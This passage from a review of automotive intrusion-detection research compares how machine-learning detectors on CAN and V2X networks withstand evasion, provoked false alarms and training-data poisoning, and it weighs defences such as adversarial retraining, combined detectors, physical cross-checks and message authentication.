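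A missed message counts as a success for the attacker even if it no longer has any effect. Longari and colleagues compared examples of the altered signals with the original attacks. Some kept their intended effect and escaped detection completely. Others escaped because the changes had made them almost identical to normal traffic, leaving little of the attack. The researchers had no test vehicle, so they couldn't determine how many of the missed attacks would have affected a car. Attack sequences prepared in advance were reliable for only two of the twelve message IDs tested, which suggests that the speed of the bus limits some of these attacks in practice.

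### Five classifiers and two kinds of error

In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) measured missed attacks separately from false alarms provoked by the attacker. They trained a neural network and four tree-based classifiers on labelled frames from the ROAD dataset. Each classifier takes only the payload of a single frame as input. They altered frames to fool the neural network, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of it, and then tested the tree-based classifiers on the same altered frames.

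The classifiers were fairly robust to provoked false alarms. They flagged at most 1.8% of altered normal frames, and usually well under 1%. They did much worse on altered attacks. The table shows the share of attack frames missed before alteration and in the worst test after it, for three of the five:

| Attack | Decision tree | Extra trees (many randomised trees) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
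| Random frames | 0% → 31% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 4% |
| False speedometer reading | 3% → 45% | 3% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Reverse light on | 2% → 95% | 2% → 50% | 11% → 46% |
| Reverse light off | 43% → 95% | 43% → 99.7% | 63% → 86% |

The shares before alteration are calculated from the paper's counts and cover all frames of each attack. Some tests on altered frames used fewer frames, which may explain why the neural network seems to improve on the speedometer attack. The comparison is still useful because the classifiers already missed many unaltered reverse-light-off frames.

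In Hossain and Moriano's tests, the neural network missed all six altered frames in the coolant-temperature attack, a 100% miss rate. It had also missed all 88 unaltered frames, so the result shows that the detector was poor but not that the alteration made it worse. Hossain and Moriano consider extra trees the most robust choice overall, with miss rates generally below 60%. On the reverse-light-off attack, however, extra trees missed nearly everything and did worse than the neural network.

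All the altered frames follow the rules of the CAN protocol, but Hossain and Moriano don't claim that the frames keep their original meaning. A command can depend on a few bits, so even a small change might cancel the command. For another attack type, no altered frame satisfied the validity rules, so the lack of missed detections isn't evidence of robustness.

### When the response does the damage

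*Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks* (Aloraini, Javed and Rana, 2024) found that false alarms provoked by attackers were a much bigger problem. The study tested a simple neural network and its own reconstruction of MTH-IDS, the layered detector by Yang and colleagues. The attacker knew nothing about either detector but had recorded normal traffic from the car.

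| Result | Simple network | MTH-IDS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal frames flagged before alteration | 14.7% | 22.9% |
| Normal frames flagged after alteration | 16.2% | 52.3% |
| Altered flood frames missed | 100% | 0% |

MTH-IDS caught every altered flood frame, but the attacker more than doubled its false alarms, so it would have looked robust in a study that measured only missed attacks. The simple network's weakness was missed attacks rather than false alarms.

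Both false-positive rates were far too high before any alteration. The normal traffic came from a recording that the detectors had not trained on, so they may have reacted partly to the change of recording. Differences in data, detectors and limits on alteration could also explain the contrast with Hossain and Moriano's 1.8%. Two studies are too few to say which result is typical.

An attacker could provoke so many false alarms that an analyst misses a real attack among them. If the car responds to alarms by automatically blocking a message ID or isolating an ECU, the attacker can deprive the driver of a function without sending a harmful command. Aloraini and colleagues warn that such manipulation could trigger actions that harm the car and its occupants. REACT is exposed to this because it treats the alarms it receives as correct.

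At a success rate of 1.8%, roughly one altered frame in 56 raises an alarm, which is enough for the attacker if a single alarm can disable a function. Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, call a false-positive rate near zero fundamental for vehicles, since automated handling of alerts could cause "massive out-of-service issues".

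### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also interfere while the detector is being trained. Demir, Erpek and colleagues simulated this in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), using V2X messages from the VeReMi Extension dataset. Each of the 94 vehicles that had data trained a detector to recognise floods of messages.

In one test, a detector trained on corrupted data learned to treat messages with a certain hidden mark as harmless. Corrupting less than 10% of one vehicle's training data was enough to make its detector miss about 90% of marked attacks. Its miss rate on ordinary attacks stayed around 30%, close to the 27% it had before, so an engineer who tested it only on those attacks would notice little change.

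Sharing the training among vehicles made this much harder. When vehicles exchanged model weights with their neighbours, the attacker had to corrupt 70 vehicles to reach the same 90%, and corrupting ten produced an average miss rate of just over 20%. But *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* found that sharing also spread the effects of false labels to vehicles several connections away from the corrupted ones. In that experiment the attacker targeted the vehicles with the best detectors, but according to the paper, a real attacker may not know which vehicles those are.

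Demir and colleagues tried to filter out falsely labelled data by looking for samples labelled "normal" that resembled attacks. Their filter found 78% of the corrupted samples but also flagged 27% of the good ones. The test contained 443 corrupted samples out of 1,582, so if the 27% applies to all the others, the filter would remove about 346 corrupted samples and 308 good ones. The filter also relied on prior knowledge of what correctly labelled data looks like. Detection still improved after filtering.

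In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (October 2026), Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues studied corrupted samples whose labels remain correct. As the number of corrupted vehicles grew, the detector's accuracy on ordinary data stayed nearly constant, but it missed more of the specially altered attacks. A filter that combined five signs of suspicious data kept the misses low. Some of those signs are specific to the corruption the team designed, so the filter may do worse against other kinds.

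Sagduyu and colleagues also treat the choice to attack or defend as a game. The attacker gains the probability of success minus a cost, and the defender can pay to reduce that probability. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, and costs the attacker the equivalent of 0.5:

gain without the filter: 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

gain with the filter: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

The filter makes the attack unprofitable even though one attempt in five would still succeed, so an imperfect defence can be worth having. But the calculation requires measuring costs and missed attacks on the same scale, and nobody knows what a real attacker's costs would be.

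### Slow change absorbed as normal

A detector that updates itself from recent traffic can adjust to a worn sensor or a new driver. It can also adjust to an attack if the attacker changes the traffic slowly enough that each update looks harmless. The detector then classifies the attack traffic as normal and may even raise an alarm when genuine traffic returns.

The studies above don't measure this failure, because they alter attacks or training data, whereas here the error comes from updates to the detector's own baseline. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by keeping an unchangeable copy of the baseline it approved and limiting the total distance that updates may move the baseline from that copy. However, a legitimate repair may change traffic by more than the limit allows, and someone would then have to approve a new baseline.

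### Retraining on altered attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered attacks to the training data with the correct labels. Dang and colleagues tested it on the detector in their software-defined network, assuming an attacker with full knowledge. The table shows accuracy against four kinds of alteration, here called A to D:

| Training data | Unaltered data | A | B | C | D |
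|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 100% | 37% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| With altered attacks of kind A | 97.9% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| With altered attacks of kind B | 99.5% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| With difficult examples of kind A | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| With difficult examples of kind B | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

Retraining the detector on one kind of alteration still left it highly vulnerable to others. Adding only examples the detector didn't already classify with confidence worked best. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the same small set of simulated attacks as the detector's other results.

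Zenden and colleagues also found that altered attacks had almost no effect after they retrained the detectors. They altered the training and test attacks with the same method, and left attacks designed against the retrained detectors to future work. Those attacks would be a harder test, because an adaptive attacker will respond to the new detector too.

Retraining can also increase false alarms. Zenden and colleagues saw a small rise for one detector, and Longari and colleagues warn that more false alarms could make a detector unusable in a car. Another option is to simplify the input, for example by smoothing out small changes, but this can remove information the detector needs to recognise an attack.

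### Diverse detectors

Detectors that use different inputs tend to have different weaknesses. One of the four detectors that Zenden and colleagues tested uses only message IDs, so changes to payloads had no effect on it. A frame counter would still detect the extra frames in a fabrication attack, even if their payloads evaded Hossain and Moriano's classifiers.

Another of Zenden and colleagues' detectors, a predictor that uses sequences of messages, also withstood the altered attacks, but the team had designed the alterations to fool a different detector. Similar predictors had some of the largest losses in Longari and colleagues' study, which targeted them directly. A detector may therefore look robust because nobody has yet designed an attack against it.

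How the car combines the detectors also matters. Suppose that one misses 20% of altered attacks and the other 30%, and that an attacker can provoke a false alarm from them 2% and 3% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Missed attacks | Provoked false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | 6% | 4.9% |
| Both must agree | 44% | 0.06% |

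A car could report to the VSOC when either detector raises an alarm but disable a function only when both do. In practice, the detectors' errors won't be fully independent, since several studies found that attacks altered to fool one detector often fooled others.

### Physical checks and message authentication

A physical cross-check can limit the damage even if the attacker knows how it works. If the car rejects any reported speed that differs by more than 5 km/h from an independent measurement, an attacker can falsify the speed by at most 5 km/h plus the measurement error. A learned threshold usually gives no such limit in physical units. This limit holds only while the attacker can't also influence the independent measurement. Many signals, such as a command to unlock a door, can't be checked against a physical measurement at all.

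Message authentication doesn't depend on what normal traffic looks like. With a 24-bit code, a device without the key has about a one in 16.8 million chance of guessing the right value for a frame, but the code takes up three of the eight payload bytes in classical CAN. A compromised sender that holds the key can still authenticate false data, as with signed V2X messages, so the car would also need a detector. According to Zenden and colleagues, most attempts to add such protection to vehicle networks either have not been widely adopted or protect only part of the communication.

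### Limiting what an alarm can do

No detector reviewed here resists every attack, so a manufacturer should also limit the harm from a wrong alarm. The car can first try responses that keep the affected function available, such as switching to a second sensor, and require independent evidence before isolating a component. It can also make disruptive responses expire unless new evidence supports them, and limit how often they occur during a journey. The response system should have no control over some functions, such as basic braking and steering.

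These limits also give a real attacker more time, so engineers have to set them separately for each function. Waiting two seconds for confirmation is reasonable for the infotainment system but could be too long for a false acceleration command. For such commands, a fixed limit on acceleration may be safer than deciding faster to disconnect a component.

### Who should run the tests

Designers tested most of these defences themselves. Longari and colleagues evaluated their own group's autoencoder, and Dang and colleagues generated the attacks used to test their own retraining method. The results may still be correct, but designers tend to test the weaknesses they have already thought of. Aloraini and colleagues tested another team's design and found that attackers could provoke false alarms, a weakness not visible in the original recall figures.

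An independent team should receive the finished detector and its response rules, then design new attacks against that version. The team should report how many attacks the detector misses and how many false alarms the attackers can provoke, both at the same threshold. On a closed track or a test bench with real ECUs, it could also check whether the altered attacks still affect the car, and whether the car's response does more harm than the attack would have.
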